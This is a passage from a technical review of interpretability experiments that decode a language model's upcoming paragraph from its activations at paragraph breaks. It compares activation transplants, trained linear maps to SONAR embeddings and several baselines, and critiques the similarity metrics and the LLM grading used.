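Taking the best of several continuations helps if the transplant gives the right topic only some of the time, but picking the best one requires the original paragraph, which isn't available to someone trying to predict what a model will write. It also raises the score of any method, including one with no information about the paragraph. If a method finds the right subject by luck once in 20 attempts, 64 attempts will include at least one success 96% of the time. The 2025 paper used the best of 64 continuations in some of its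 later experiments, and those scores are informative only if the baselines get 64 attempts too. Choosing the topic on which most of the continuations agree would not require the original, but agreement can mislead. For example, all three astrophysics transplants mentioned artificial intelligence.

### Variants and larger models

There appears to be no published replication of the paragraph transplant on a model larger than Gemma 2 9B. The closest thing to a replication is the 2025 paper, which used a smaller model and more varied texts. Its transplants had an average cosine similarity of 0.33 to the originals, compared with 0.79 (a distance of 0.214) in 2024 with the same embedding model. Both changes probably contributed to the drop, but their effects cannot be separated using the two papers' results. Pochinkov, Volkova and colleagues list tests on models of other sizes as future work.

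*When Chain-of-Thought Fails* (2026) uses a similar transplant for a different purpose. It takes the activation at one token of a model's step-by-step reasoning and inserts it, at a single layer, into a run in which the same model has to answer the question directly. The experiment also includes a control that the paragraph studies lack. For LLaMA 3.1 8B, the researchers took the transplants that had produced the right answer and replaced each vector with a partly or wholly random one of the same norm. With wholly random directions, 20.7% still produced the right answer. The second prompt contains the question, so disturbing the activations may sometimes be enough to make the model answer correctly. An empty context contains no question, so a more informative control for paragraph studies would be to transplant the activation from a paragraph break in an unrelated text.

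*Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026) uses the same kind of transplant at three late layers of LLaMA 3.1 8B and Qwen 2.5 7B. The models always take the most probable token, so any change in the answer must come from the transplant. The paragraph experiments use random sampling, which accounts for part of the difference between a transplant and its original.

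The nearest evidence for larger models comes from rhymes. Ma and Rui transplanted activations between couplets with different rhyme words in open models of up to 70 billion parameters, leaving the rest of the couplet in place, and counted how often the model's second line rhymed with the transplanted word. Transplanting at the newline worked in Gemma 3 27B, where the rate peaked at 63% at layer 33. It had no effect in the smaller Gemma 3 models and none above noise in Llama 3 models from 1B to 70B. Transplanting at the rhyme word itself reached 85% or more in the Llama models from 3B upwards. So, at least for rhymes, the newline does not reliably hold more information in larger models, and a paragraph transplant on a 70B model could succeed or fail.

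*Narrative Lookahead in LLMs* (2026) studies longer texts in four models of 24 to 32 billion parameters, with 500 stories from each. It saves activations at the ends of sentences and uses probes, text-only predictors and steering. It does not transplant activations into an empty context.

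## Training a map from the activation to the next paragraph

A transplant can miss information that the activation at the break contains. Pochinkov and colleagues therefore also trained a linear map to predict a text embedding of the next paragraph directly from the activations. A separate model then turns the predicted embedding into text. They call this method TAE ParaScope, for "text autoencoder", or SONAR ParaScope, after the embedding model.

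### Why the embedding needs a decoder

Most text-embedding models, including all-mpnet-base-v2, which scored the 2024 transplants, can turn a paragraph into a vector but cannot turn a vector back into a paragraph. With such a model, a researcher could predict an embedding and look up the closest stored paragraph, but this could not produce a new one. A text autoencoder has an encoder that compresses a passage into a vector and a decoder that rebuilds the passage from that vector.

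Other researchers have trained decoders for existing embedding models. *Literature Review of Text AutoEncoders*, a survey from the same project, reports that one such decoder, Vec2Text, recovers 60% of 32-token texts exactly but only 8% of 128-token texts. In the survey's test of three autoencoders on one of its own paragraphs, SONAR worked best.

*SONAR* (Duquenne, Schwenk and Sagot, 2023) is an encoder and decoder built at Meta, mainly for translation between 200 languages. The encoder produces a vector for every token and averages these into a single vector of 1,024 numbers. The decoder writes the text one token at a time and can attend only to that vector and its own previous output.

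SONAR was trained mostly to translate. Its loss also has two smaller terms, one that pulls a sentence and its translation towards the same vector and one that trains the model to rebuild a sentence from a corrupted copy. Giving plain reconstruction the same weight as translation raised the reconstruction score from 28.6 to 94.6 out of 100, averaged over the 200 languages, but it also raised the share of sentences whose nearest neighbour in another language was not their translation from 1.3% to 15.9%. The final model scores 41.7 on reconstruction, so its vectors encode meaning more faithfully than wording. In the paper's example, the decoder keeps every name in a long English sentence about a diabetes researcher but changes "cautioned" to "warned" and "early days" to "early stages". This suits the paragraph experiments, where the map has to predict what the next paragraph is about rather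 than its exact words.

SONAR works best on sentences, and paragraphs are longer. *Large Concept Models* (Barrault, Duquenne and colleagues, 2024) found that its reconstructions were markedly worse for segments of more than 250 characters. The original migraine paragraph from the earlier examples has 294 characters. The literature review's author found that whole paragraphs came back nearly word for word, but with occasional errors in the details. For example, a remark that one can embed a text in French and decode it in English came back with the two languages swapped. Still, SONAR loses little compared with the map. In the 2025 paper, paragraphs that were encoded and decoded with SONAR, without the map, had a mean cosine similarity of 0.94 to the originals.

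### Fitting the map

Let $a$ be the list of attention and MLP outputs that the researcher saved at a break, and let $p$ be the paragraph the model then wrote. The method has four steps:

1. Standardise each number in $a$ with its mean $\mu_j$ and standard deviation $\sigma_j$ over many breaks: $z_j = (a_j - \mu_j)/\sigma_j$.
2. Encode the paragraph with SONAR: $y = \mathrm{Enc}(p)$.
3. Fit a matrix $W$ and a constant vector $c$ that minimise the squared error over $N$ breaks,

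$$\frac{1}{1024\,N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\lVert W z_i + c - y_i\rVert^2 .$$

4. For a new break, compute $\hat{y} = Wz + c$ and decode it: $\hat{p} = \mathrm{Dec}(\hat{y})$.

According to the earlier forum post, the map predicts a normalised version of the SONAR vector, so the researcher has to undo the normalisation before decoding. SONAR's decoder then generates the text, whereas after a transplant the language model under study generates it.

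Standardising the inputs makes gradient descent find a good map faster, since otherwise a few activations with very large values would dominate the updates. It does not change which linear map is best, because $W$ and $c$ can absorb any rescaling. Pochinkov and colleagues calculated the means and standard deviations from the first 10,000 responses, which contain about 100,000 breaks. They used Welford's algorithm, which updates them one sample at a time without holding all the activations in memory.

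They trained the map on 100,000 breaks in batches of 1,024 for 10 passes through the data (epochs), which comes to fewer than 1,000 updates. The learning rate started at 2 × 10⁻⁵ and fell by a fifth after each epoch. They applied a weight decay of 10⁻⁷, which pulls the weights very slightly towards zero.

The two published accounts give different input sizes. In the paper, the input is 73,728 numbers per break, taken from the last 12 layers. The forum post gives 61,440, which would be only ten layers, but it also lists layers 16 to 27, which is twelve. The researchers may have trained more than one version. Anyone repeating the experiment should probably use twelve layers, since both accounts support that number. According to the post, using all 28 layers gave about the same results and took longer to train.

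### How much the map can learn from 100,000 breaks

With 73,728 inputs and 1,024 outputs, the map has about 75.5 million weights. Each output has its own 73,728 weights, and the 100,000 training samples provide fewer than 1.4 samples per weight. An exact least-squares fit would be a poor choice here. Even if the targets were pure noise, it would appear to explain about 74% of their variance in the training data. For roughly Gaussian inputs, the expected squared error on new breaks would be

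$$\sigma^2\left(1 + \frac{p}{n-p-1}\right) \approx 3.8\,\sigma^2,$$

where $p$ is the number of weights per output, $n$ the number of samples and $\sigma^2$ the variance that no linear map can predict. The samples are also not independent, because the 100,000 paragraphs come from about 10,000 responses and paragraphs in the same response share a topic. For the same reason, a researcher should assign whole responses to the training or test set. If paragraphs from one response end up in both, the map can score well on the test set by recognising the response.

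The forum post reports a loss of 0.750 on the training data and 0.784 on held-out data for the version it lists with 61,440 inputs. The map fell well short of fitting the training data exactly, and the gap between the two losses is small for a map with so many weights. The low learning rate and short training probably kept it from fitting noise, since the weight decay is too weak to explain the small gap.

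A held-out loss of 0.784 means little without knowing how much the targets vary. If the researchers scaled every number in the SONAR vectors to unit variance, a map that always predicted the average vector would have a loss of about 1, and the trained map would explain

$$1 - \frac{0.784}{1} \approx 22\%$$

of the variance. This is an inference, since the post says that the target was normalised but not how. The size of the loss supports it. Barrault and colleagues report squared distances of about 0.2 between predicted and true sentence vectors, summed over all 1,024 numbers. An average of 0.784 per number would be thousands of times larger, so the map's targets must have been on a different scale.

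The 22% of variance explained doesn't measure how much of the paragraph's meaning was recovered. Much of the variation between SONAR vectors reflects wording and length, and some comes from random sampling, which no decoder can predict. A researcher could estimate the limit set by this randomness by regenerating each paragraph twice from its full context. If the standardised vectors of the two versions differ by a mean squared distance of $d^2$ per number, the best possible predictor can explain about $1 - d^2/2$ of the variance. For example, with $d^2 = 0.6$ the limit would be 70%, and 22% would be almost a third of it.

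The researchers also trained a nonlinear map with two hidden layers of 8,192 units each. It takes 61,440 inputs and has about 579 million weights, nine times as many as the linear map. Its held-out loss was 0.758, which means it explained about 24% of the variance on the same assumption, but the decoded text was not appreciably better. The two maps tended to do well and badly on the same paragraphs. Kendall's τ between their scores was 0.82, on a scale where 1 means two methods rank all paragraphs in the same order and 0 means the rankings are unrelated. Pochinkov and colleagues left the nonlinear results out of their main comparison.

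A linear map may be able to extract most of the information these layers hold about the next paragraph, or the dataset may have been too small for the larger map to learn more. Training both maps on more of the 10 million available paragraphs would help distinguish these explanations.

### What the decoded paragraphs look like

The map's paragraphs usually have the right subject, even where the transplant lost it, but they are repetitive and lose the details. The original migraine paragraph says that understanding one's triggers is the first step towards managing the symptoms. The map's version also starts with "Understanding your migraine" but doesn't mention triggers. Its three sentences use the word "symptoms" five times and repeatedly advise the reader to manage and prevent them.

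The original poetry conference paragraph describes the 2015 CDI Poetry Conference in Toronto, with more than 200 poets and scholars. The map produced the "CDF International Conference on Poetry 2019" in Cologne, which was celebrating its 35th anniversary and had exhibitions on "poetry, poetry, and literature". "CDF" may be a partial trace of "CDI" or a coincidence.

In the other three printed examples, the map:

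- kept the new investment rules and the opening words "In the meantime";
- replaced meritocracy with "the legacy of pluralism" in a vague conclusion about humanity;
- turned the quotation from a company president into another quotation, about new premises, and printed it twice.

The wrong details may come from SONAR's decoder, which is itself a language model. Duquenne and colleagues warn that when their decoder rebuilds a text, it may use its own knowledge of language to restore information that the vector lacks. For example, a decoder that receives a vector meaning roughly "prestigious poetry conference" may add a plausible location, such as Cologne. Transplants have the same problem.

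### Why squared error produces vague text

The repetition and vagueness are what one would expect from the training objective. When several paragraphs are possible for the same input $z$, the expected squared error of a prediction $\hat{y}$ splits into two parts:

$$\mathbb{E}\,\lVert \hat{y} - y\rVert^2 = \lVert \hat{y} - \mathbb{E}[y \mid z]\rVert^2 + \mathbb{E}\,\lVert y - \mathbb{E}[y \mid z]\rVert^2 .$$

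The second part does not depend on the prediction, so the best prediction is the average of the possible vectors. Suppose after the bread paragraph the model is equally likely to write about a lighthouse's lens or about its keeper. The best prediction is then halfway between the two vectors. It keeps the shared topic of lighthouses but mixes the details about the lens and the keeper. It may not correspond to any paragraph that a person or a model would write, but the decoder still has to turn it into text.

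Barrault and colleagues observed this pattern when they trained models to predict the SONAR vector of the next sentence from the sentences before it. They trained one version on squared error and others with diffusion, which learns to generate one plausible vector instead of the average. The table compares the squared-error model with one of the diffusion models:

| Measure | Squared error | Diffusion |
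|---|---|---|
| Squared distance to the true next sentence (web text) | 0.204 | 0.265 |
| The same distance after decoding to text and encoding again | 0.261 | 0.261 |
| Coherence of generated stories, from 0 to 1 | 0.482 | 0.938 |

The squared-error model's predicted vectors were closer to the true sentence. Once SONAR turned them into text, the model lost this advantage, and its stories were much less coherent. Barrault and colleagues suggest averaging as a possible explanation. The paragraph map has a similar task, and according to the forum post, a language model judged only 1.9% of the map's outputs to be at least mostly coherent.

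The model's random sampling only partly explains why several paragraphs are possible. At a temperature of 0.3, regenerated paragraphs are usually close to the originals, so the next paragraph is fairly well determined for the model. But if a linear map recovers only some of the information in the activations, many more paragraphs are equally likely given that information. For example, the map might predict general migraine advice because it doesn't recover the part of the activation that indicates triggers.

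In informal tests by the literature review's author, adding random noise to a SONAR vector made the decoded text begin to break down when the cosine similarity between the noisy and original vectors fell below about 0.9, though this varied from text to text. If the map explains about 22% of the variance, its standardised predictions typically correlate with the targets at only about 0.47 ($\sqrt{0.22}$). Errors that pull a vector towards the average are probably less disruptive than random ones, which may be why the map's output is still mostly readable.

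The forum post suggests training the map on the text that SONAR decodes from its prediction instead of on the distance between vectors. The loss would then be

$$-\sum_{t}\log P_{\mathrm{Dec}}(w_t \mid w_{<t}, \hat{y}),$$

where $w_t$ is token $t$ of the true paragraph. This penalises a prediction only as far as it makes the true text unlikely, so errors that do not affect the text cost nothing. *SONAR-LLM* (2025) uses this kind of loss to train a model that predicts the next sentence, with SONAR's encoder and decoder frozen.

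The post also suggests fine-tuning SONAR to cope better with imprecise vectors. *Omnilingual SONAR* (2026), which describes a successor to SONAR, fine-tunes the decoder while keeping the encoder fixed, but does so to adapt the decoder to a new embedding space. No published paragraph map appears to use either of the post's suggestions.

### Predicting an outline of the whole response

Pochinkov and colleagues also tested whether the activations just before a response contain a plan for all of it. They had a 70-billion-parameter Llama model summarise each response as an outline of four or five numbered points with short sub-points, and encoded the outline with SONAR. They then trained a linear map of the same design to predict the outline's vector from Llama 3.2 3B's activations at the newline after the prompt.

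GPT-4o-mini compared the decoded outlines with the originals and found at least a minor match in subject for 61% and at least a moderate match for 54%. These grades probably correspond to "vaguely similar field" and "related general domain" on the rubric, so an outline with a moderate match may still be about a different subject. Only 24% of the outlines shared even minimal detail with the original. The share for the paragraph map was more than twice as high, though the paper gives it as 57% in one place and 52% in another.

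The printed examples range from fairly close to absurd. An outline about waterfowl trends along the Pacific Flyway became one about Pacific waterfowl, their habitats and conservation. An outline about college costs and student loans became a list about "1st Grade School Expenditure" that repeats "Increased Expenditure" to the end. An outline about *Homo floresiensis*, a small extinct human species, became one about "small-scale dinosaurs".

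The researchers conclude that a model of this size either does not plan at the scale of an outline or encodes the plan in a way that a linear map cannot recover. They consider the first more likely because of their experiments with individual layers and tokens. But those experiments used Gemma 2 9B on short texts with two topics, so they are weak evidence about how Llama 3.2 3B prepares a full article.

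The outline map might also fail for other reasons. The averaging problem is probably worse for a whole document than for a paragraph, because a response can develop in many more ways. SONAR may also lose much of an outline, which is longer than a typical sentence and has a nested structure. The researchers compared the decoded outlines with outlines that Gemma 3 27B wrote after seeing the full text. That comparison measures how well two summaries of the same text agree, but not how much of an outline SONAR preserves. Passing the original outlines through SONAR and scoring the results would measure that.

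The model may also not need to store an outline at one token, because the prompt already lists the topics and attention can return to it at every later step. The plan might be spread across the prompt's tokens, or the model might work out each part as it writes it. The prompt also makes the positive result harder to interpret, because a good match in subject does not show that the activations contain more information than the prompt.

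### Other trained readers of activations

Later methods train a language model to describe activations in words, so they do not need a separate embedding. LatentQA, by Pan, Chen and Steinhardt, is an early example. According to *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), the researchers collect activations while the model processes a prompt designed to produce a particular attribute, such as a persona or a goal. They pair each activation with a question and answer about that attribute, then fine-tune a language model to answer the question from the activation. Unlike the model in a transplant, this reader is trained to take activations as input. The review lists poor generalisation as a possible limitation.

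*Activation Oracles* (2025) addresses this limitation. Earlier activation readers learned narrow tasks, such as describing what a model believes about its user, and researchers mostly tested them on similar tasks. Activation Oracles are language models trained on a much wider range of questions and tested on tasks very different from their training. Neuronpedia (2026), a platform for interpretability research, describes another approach, natural language autoencoders. One model describes an activation in words, and a second model tries to rebuild the activation from the description. If the rebuilt activation is close to the original, the description must have captured much of what was in it.

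None of these readers appears to have been tested in published work on a paragraph that the model had not yet written. A researcher could easily run such a test by giving the reader the activation at a paragraph break, asking what the next paragraph will be about, and comparing the answer with the paragraph the model then writes. The reader produces text directly, so it would not have to average over vectors. But the reader would be a large language model, which could predict the next paragraph from slight cues about the text before it. A correct answer would therefore be harder to credit to the activation than a correct prediction from a linear map.

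Trained readers can also be hard to reproduce. *Doc2LoRA Provides Decodable Representations of Scientific Ideas* (2026) tried to use LatentQA as a baseline but could not reproduce it from the released code and model. The researchers instead inserted averaged activations from a scientific document into a prompt for Qwen3-4B. A question about the document's topic produced the answer that the document was empty. A prompt that began a scientific abstract produced continuations with some information about the topic, but the signal was weak and 100 of 500 outputs collapsed into repetition. The model had already processed these documents in full, so their content should be easier to recover than that of a paragraph not yet written.

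## Scoring the decoded paragraph against lower and upper limits

A transplant and a trained map both produce a paragraph, and the researcher must judge how similar it is to the one the model actually wrote. A cosine similarity of 0.55 is hard to interpret without reference scores. It means the decoder recovered almost nothing if unrelated paragraphs by the same model score 0.50, but nearly everything recoverable if two paragraphs the model writes from the same context score only 0.60. Pochinkov and colleagues (2025) therefore scored several reference texts in the same way as the decoded ones.

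### The reference texts

The lower limit is the text that Llama 3.2 3B writes from a blank context, without a transplant. Its similarity to the original shows how much two texts resemble each other merely because the same model wrote both.

The lower limit is easy to beat. Suppose a decoder recovers only that the article is about migraines. Its paragraphs will resemble the originals far more than blank-context texts do, even if it can't tell the paragraph on triggers from the one on medication. To check for this, a researcher could also score each decoded paragraph against the other paragraphs of the same article. If those scores are about as high as the scores against the correct paragraphs, the decoder has found the subject and nothing specific to the next paragraph. The 2025 study includes no such comparison.

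The cheat-K baselines again control for the next-token leak by supplying the first K true tokens, this time with K = 1, 5 and 10. The earlier forum post gives the example of a heading for a pumpkin soup recipe. Cheat-1 supplies only the marker for bold type. Cheat-5 also supplies "Simple Recipe for an", which reveals that a recipe is coming but not what it is for.

The researchers left out a paragraph if the K revealed tokens would make up more than half of it, so a paragraph needs at least 10 tokens to count for cheat-5 and at least 20 for cheat-10. The soup heading has about 13, so it counts for cheat-5 but not for cheat-10. The baselines' averages therefore cover different sets of paragraphs, with fewer headings as K grows. A fair comparison would score the transplant and the map on the same paragraphs as the baseline, but the researchers do not state whether they did this.

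For the upper limit, called regeneration, Llama receives the prompt and its own text up to the break, then writes the paragraph again. The new version differs somewhat from the original because of random sampling.

Regeneration is not a strict limit, however, because a second random version is not the best possible guess at the original. Let $u$ and $v$ be the embeddings of two versions from the same context, both scaled to length 1, and let $m$ be the average embedding of all the versions the model might write. Then

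$$\mathbb{E}[u \cdot v] = \lVert m\rVert^2, \qquad \mathbb{E}\!\left[u \cdot \frac{m}{\lVert m\rVert}\right] = \lVert m\rVert \;\ge\; \lVert m\rVert^2 .$$

The left-hand expression is the similarity between two random versions, and the right-hand one is the score of a guess in the average direction. If regeneration scores 0.82 on average, the best guess could average between 0.82 and $\sqrt{0.82} \approx 0.91$, depending on how much predictability varies from break to break. A decoder that always wrote the most typical paragraph might therefore beat regeneration.

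The last reference text is the true paragraph after SONAR has encoded and decoded it. It sets an upper limit only for the trained map, whose output also passes through SONAR's decoder. Because it is made from the true paragraph, it doesn't measure how predictable that paragraph was. Random sampling and SONAR's losses both limit how well the map can do, so a regenerated paragraph that SONAR has encoded and decoded would give a tighter limit, but the study doesn't report one.

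### Similarity scores

For the main comparison, Pochinkov and colleagues embedded the texts with Qwen3-Embedding-0.6B. They also report scores from all-mpnet-base-v2, the older model that the 2024 study used, and from BLEURT, a model trained to rate a text against a reference much as human judges rate translations.

| Text | Cosine, Qwen3 | Qwen3, rescaled | Cosine, all-mpnet-base-v2 | BLEURT |
|---|---|---|---|---|
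| Blank context | 0.20 | 0 | – | 0.192 |
| Transplant | 0.43 | 0.37 | 0.33 | 0.364 |
| Cheat-5 | 0.50 | 0.48 | 0.44 | 0.396 |
| Trained map | 0.55 | 0.56 | 0.51 | 0.404 |
| Regeneration | 0.82 | 1 | 0.82 | 0.619 |
| SONAR, encoded and decoded | 0.94 | – | – | – |

The rescaled column puts the blank context at 0 and regeneration at 1:

$$r = \frac{s - s_{\text{blank}}}{s_{\text{regeneration}} - s_{\text{blank}}}, \qquad r_{\text{transplant}} = \frac{0.43 - 0.20}{0.82 - 0.20} \approx 0.37 .$$

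The transplant covers a little over a third of the distance between the no-information and full-context scores, cheat-5 about half, and the map somewhat more than half (0.56). If the best possible guess scored 0.91 instead of 0.82, the map's figure would fall to 0.49.

The comparison depends on the embedding model. Regeneration scores 0.82 with both models, but the gap between the map and the transplant is 0.12 with Qwen3 and 0.18 with all-mpnet-base-v2. The raw all-mpnet-base-v2 scores alone would make the transplant look worse. Tacheny (2026), in *What Does a Cosine of 0.8 Mean?*, explains why raw values do not carry over between models. Cosines usually rank sentence pairs by similarity in the same order as people do, but each model's scores fall within their own narrow range. For each of six models, Tacheny fits an increasing function that converts cosines into human ratings, and the converted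 scores are largely consistent across models.

Rescaling between the blank context and regeneration is a cruder version of this idea. It fixes the two ends of the scale but assumes the scale is linear between them, which matters when one method is less consistent than another. Suppose decoder A scores 0.1 on one paragraph and 0.9 on another, while decoder B scores 0.55 on both. B has the higher average, 0.55 against 0.50. But if human ratings followed the square of the cosine, A would average 0.41 and B 0.30. The transplant looks more like A, since Pochinkov and colleagues observe that it often misses the paragraph completely but can also come quite close. The map's lead in average cosine may therefore depend partly on the assumption that the scale is linear.

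The methods rank in the same order on BLEURT, but their scores are closer together. Rescaled in the same way, the scores are 0.40 for the transplant, 0.48 for cheat-5 and 0.50 for the map, so the map's advantage over cheat-5 almost disappears. Individual scores also vary a lot. With all-mpnet-base-v2, the standard deviation was 0.20 for both the map and the transplant, more than the difference between their averages.

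### Grades from a language model

A single similarity score can't distinguish a paragraph with the right subject and wrong facts from one that only has a similar style. Pochinkov and colleagues therefore had GPT-4o-mini, a small OpenAI model, grade each text against the original on several scales. It had to write a short justification first.

The subject scale runs from 0 to 4, and the rubric illustrates each grade:

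- 0, unrelated subjects: corporate law and particle physics;
- 1, vaguely similar field: biology and physics;
- 2, related general domain: history and archaeology;
- 3, same subject: two texts on the ancient Mayans;
- 4, identical focus: two texts on ancient Mayan architecture.

The scale for details runs from 0 to 3. A grade of 1 means the texts share basic details but no specifics, 2 means they also share some supporting facts, and 3 means precise or technical details match. A grade of −1 on either scale means there was nothing to compare. A separate 0-to-3 scale for coherence measures only how well the text reads.

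The table gives the percentage of texts that reached each level. The coherence figures and cheat-5's subject figure come from the earlier forum post, and the others come from the 2025 paper.

| Text | Related subject or better | Minimal detail or better | Moderate detail or better | Mostly coherent or better |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Blank context | 4% | – | – | – |
| Transplant | 43% | 52% | 15% | 53% |
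| Cheat-5 | 55% | 55% | 17% | – |
| Cheat-10 | 51% | – | – | 50% |
| Trained map | 76% | 57% | 3% | 2% |
| Regeneration | 99% | – | 79% | 81% |

The map is much better than the transplant at recovering the subject, but it recovers specific details less often. This fits the map's training objective, which favours an average over the possible paragraphs. Even a regenerated paragraph shares moderate detail with the original only 79% of the time, so 100% is not a realistic target.

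The paper's sentence about moderate detail is ambiguous and can be read as saying that the map, at 3%, falls just short of cheat-5, at 17%. The forum post gives 15.4% for the transplant, 17.2% for cheat-5 and 3.6% for the map, so the transplant is the one that falls just short. The paper also gives two figures for the map's minimal detail. The lower one, 52%, is probably the transplant's figure, included by mistake, because the post gives 59.2% for the map and 52.3% for the transplant.

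The map's lead over cheat-10 on subject, 76% against 51%, looks too large. The forum post gives cheat-5 55%, but ten true tokens should reveal the subject at least as well as five. The different sets of paragraphs might explain this, or the judge may have been inconsistent, or one of the figures may be wrong. At the looser threshold of a vaguely similar field, cheat-10 reaches 84% and the map 83%. The claim that the map finds the subject better than ten true tokens do therefore depends on the stricter threshold and on an odd figure for cheat-10.

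"Related subject or better" is also a generous category. The transplant that produced a paragraph on sleep instead of migraines might well score a 2, since both are common health topics, so the transplant's 43% includes paragraphs on the wrong subject. Specific names were harder for both methods. According to the forum post, 57% of the map's paragraphs named people, places or other entities at least vaguely similar in kind to those in the original, compared with 30% for the transplant, 44% for cheat-5 and 76% for cheat-10.

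Coherence depends mostly on which model wrote the text. Llama writes the transplant's continuations, and 97% of them were at least partly coherent. SONAR's decoder writes the map's paragraphs, and 72% of them were, slightly more than the 68% for cheat-1. A low coherence score is a reason not to show the decoded text to someone who has to act on it, but it is weak evidence about what the activations contain.

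The first author adjusted the grading procedure until it mostly matched his own intuitions, and the researchers report no check against independent human raters. The scales are also correlated. For the map's paragraphs, Kendall's τ was 0.61 between the grades for entities and subject, and 0.58 between length and subject. In the post, the author suggests that the map's grades move together because an incoherent output lowers all of them. Good results on several scales are therefore weaker evidence than they would be if the scales were independent.

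The map and the transplant do not always succeed on the same paragraphs. Kendall's τ between their scores was 0.43, about half the τ between the linear and nonlinear maps' scores. The correlation may arise only because some paragraphs are easier for any method to predict.

### What "about five tokens" means

Pochinkov and colleagues summarise their results by saying that the decoded information is equivalent to five or more tokens of future text, and elsewhere compare it to a lookahead of five to ten tokens. The claim rests on matching scores. If $S(K)$ is the average score of cheat-K, a method is worth $K^*$ tokens when

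$$S(K^*) = s_{\text{method}} .$$

With Qwen3, the map scores 0.55, a little above cheat-5 at 0.50, so it is worth more than five tokens. The transplant scores 0.43 and is below cheat-5 on every measure in the two tables, though only slightly on detail, so "about five" is an overestimate for it. The map beats cheat-5 on every similarity measure except moderate detail, where it is far behind. The number of tokens therefore depends on the method and the measure.

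Two texts can be equally close to the original in different ways, so the equivalence does not mean that the model has already chosen its next five tokens or that a decoder can recover them. For example, the map's paragraph about the poetry conference begins quite differently from the original but is about the right kind of event.

Five tokens can also reveal very different amounts about a paragraph. The original migraine paragraph begins "Understanding your migraine triggers is", which reveals the subject and most of the argument. The opening of the meritocracy paragraph, "In conclusion, the concept", shows only that the paragraph is a conclusion. The average over all paragraphs combines both kinds of opening. Even two tokens can be enough when a paragraph opens with the name of its topic, as in the 2024 study.

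The model that continues from the five tokens sees no other text, not even the title or the instructions, while the activations at the break come from a run that had seen both. A decoder may therefore match cheat-5 mainly because the activations contain the article's subject, which a reader would know from the title. But the true tokens also contain the results of random choices made after the break, which no decoder could recover from the activations.

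When Pochinkov and colleagues plotted similarity against the number of revealed tokens, ten tokens already gave a close match. The curve levelled off at about 20, and even 100 tokens made no substantial difference. Near the plateau, a small change in a method's score corresponds to a large change in $K^*$, so a claim that a decoder is equivalent to 30 or 50 revealed tokens would mean little.

Embedding models also give extra weight to the start of a text, as the researchers acknowledge. In *Quantifying Positional Biases in Text Embedding Models*, Lee, Goel and Ramchandran (2024) inserted irrelevant text into documents and compared the embeddings before and after. Inserting it at the start lowered the cosine similarity to the original by up to 12.3% more than inserting it at the end. They also estimated each sentence's contribution to a document's embedding and found that earlier sentences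 contributed more. This held after they shuffled the sentences, so it was not only because people put the important points first. In the shuffled texts, the correlation between a sentence's position and its contribution was fairly weak, at −0.08 to −0.13 depending on the type of model.

Newer embedding models have the same tendency. *Benchmarking the Myopic Trap* (2025) compared the embedding of a whole passage with those of its beginning, middle and end, using passages similar in kind to the paragraph data. For all six models and both collections of passages, one of them from FineWeb-Edu, the beginning was closest to the whole. With OpenAI's text-embedding-3-large, the similarities on FineWeb-Edu were 0.90 for the beginning, 0.74 for the middle and 0.78 for the end. The effect may be smaller here, because the migraine paragraph has only 46 words, while the passages averaged 339 words in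 FineWeb-Edu and 146 in the other collection.

Neither study tested Qwen3-Embedding, but Yu, Han and Park (2026), in *Is Position Bias in Dense Retrievers Built In—or Learned from Data?*, cite earlier findings that it also favours openings. Their own experiments suggest that the bias comes largely from training. They fine-tuned eight language models to match questions with documents, and varied where in the documents the answers appeared. Models trained with answers only at the beginning, or only at the end, became best at finding answers in that position. Training on an even mixture of positions reduced the sensitivity to position by 56–87%. A researcher could use an embedding model trained this way to score decoded paragraphs.

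The embedding model's extra weight on opening words probably favours the cheat baselines. If the revealed tokens are scored as part of the text, a cheat-5 paragraph opens with exactly the right words. The transplant benefits less, because it carries over only the probabilities for the first token, and the map doesn't benefit directly. "Five tokens" may then understate what the transplant and the map recover. Deleting the first K tokens of the original and of every generated text before embedding them would remove the effect, because the score would cover only text that was not revealed.

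The researchers also mention that a model given only the first few tokens of a short paragraph has no information about its intended length, so it may keep writing past the point where the original stopped. This would lower the baseline's score and make the decoders look better by comparison. The effects of opening and length bias the comparison in opposite directions, and nobody has measured which is larger.

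### Checks for a claimed decoding

Someone reading a new claim that a method can decode upcoming text could check the following:

- Do the researchers report a blank-context score and a regeneration score from the same embedding model, on the same paragraphs? Scores from different models or embedding spaces are not comparable. For example, the post *using base lcms to monitor llms*, which LessWrong's automated filter rejected, reports a cosine of 0.53 for a predictor that sees only text, but measures it between SONAR vectors, so it can't be set beside the map's 0.55.
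- Does the decoded paragraph match its own original better than it matches other paragraphs from the same response?
- How many true tokens does the baseline need to reach the same score, and do those tokens usually name the topic?
- Does the result survive if one removes the opening words from all the texts?
- Did every method get the same number of attempts, and did the researchers choose the best attempt by looking at the original?
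- If a language model did the grading, how often did it agree with people, and which grade counts as a success?
- Can someone who has read only the preceding text do just as well?

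## Comparing activations with predictors that see only the text

In the paragraph studies, researchers embedded the decoded paragraph and the original and compared the two vectors to measure how similar the texts were. Embeddings can also provide a baseline for the activations. A researcher embeds only the text before the break, trains a predictor on that vector, and checks whether a predictor trained on the activations does better. If it does not, someone with only the text could have predicted the next paragraph equally well without access to the model.

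### How much the preceding text gives away

A blank context is a weak baseline for a decoder because it contains no information about the article. In the 2024 experiment, the prompt had the form "Tell me about topic 1 in k words", followed by the same request for topic 2. A short program could copy the second topic from this prompt and ask any language model for a paragraph on it. Those paragraphs would nearly always fall in the correct one of the 20 clusters, even though the program used no activations. The transplanted activations did carry the topic into a run that lacked the prompt, but the activations at the break may have held little more than a copy of the instruction.

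Pochinkov and colleagues point out that in cohesive texts, a model's memory of earlier text is hard to separate from its planning of later text. Their own 2024 experiment has the same problem. Its texts change topic abruptly, so the first paragraph gives no hint of the second, but the instruction does, and the model can attend to it at the break.

Remembering and planning also overlap. To continue correctly after the paragraph on bread, the model has to compute that the first request is met and the second is due. An activation that favours lighthouses over bread reflects that step, even if the step is simple. A text-only predictor has to learn the same step, which is easy with two-topic prompts because the second topic always follows the first.

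The writing prompts of the 2025 study are less explicit, but they still give a title, a list of topics and an approximate length. At the fifth break, a reader can also use the preceding four or so paragraphs. Pochinkov and colleagues argue in that paper that a decoder should outperform baselines without access to the model's internal representations, but none of their four baselines predicts from the preceding text alone. The blank context and cheat-K lack the article up to the break, regeneration uses all the model's activations, and the SONAR reconstruction starts from the true paragraph.

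### The information limit

Let $X$ be all the text up to the break, including the prompt, $A$ the activations at the break and $Y$ the next paragraph. Because the model computes $A$ from $X$ with fixed weights, knowing $A$ in addition to $X$ reveals nothing new about $Y$, and

$$I(A;Y) \le I(X;Y),$$

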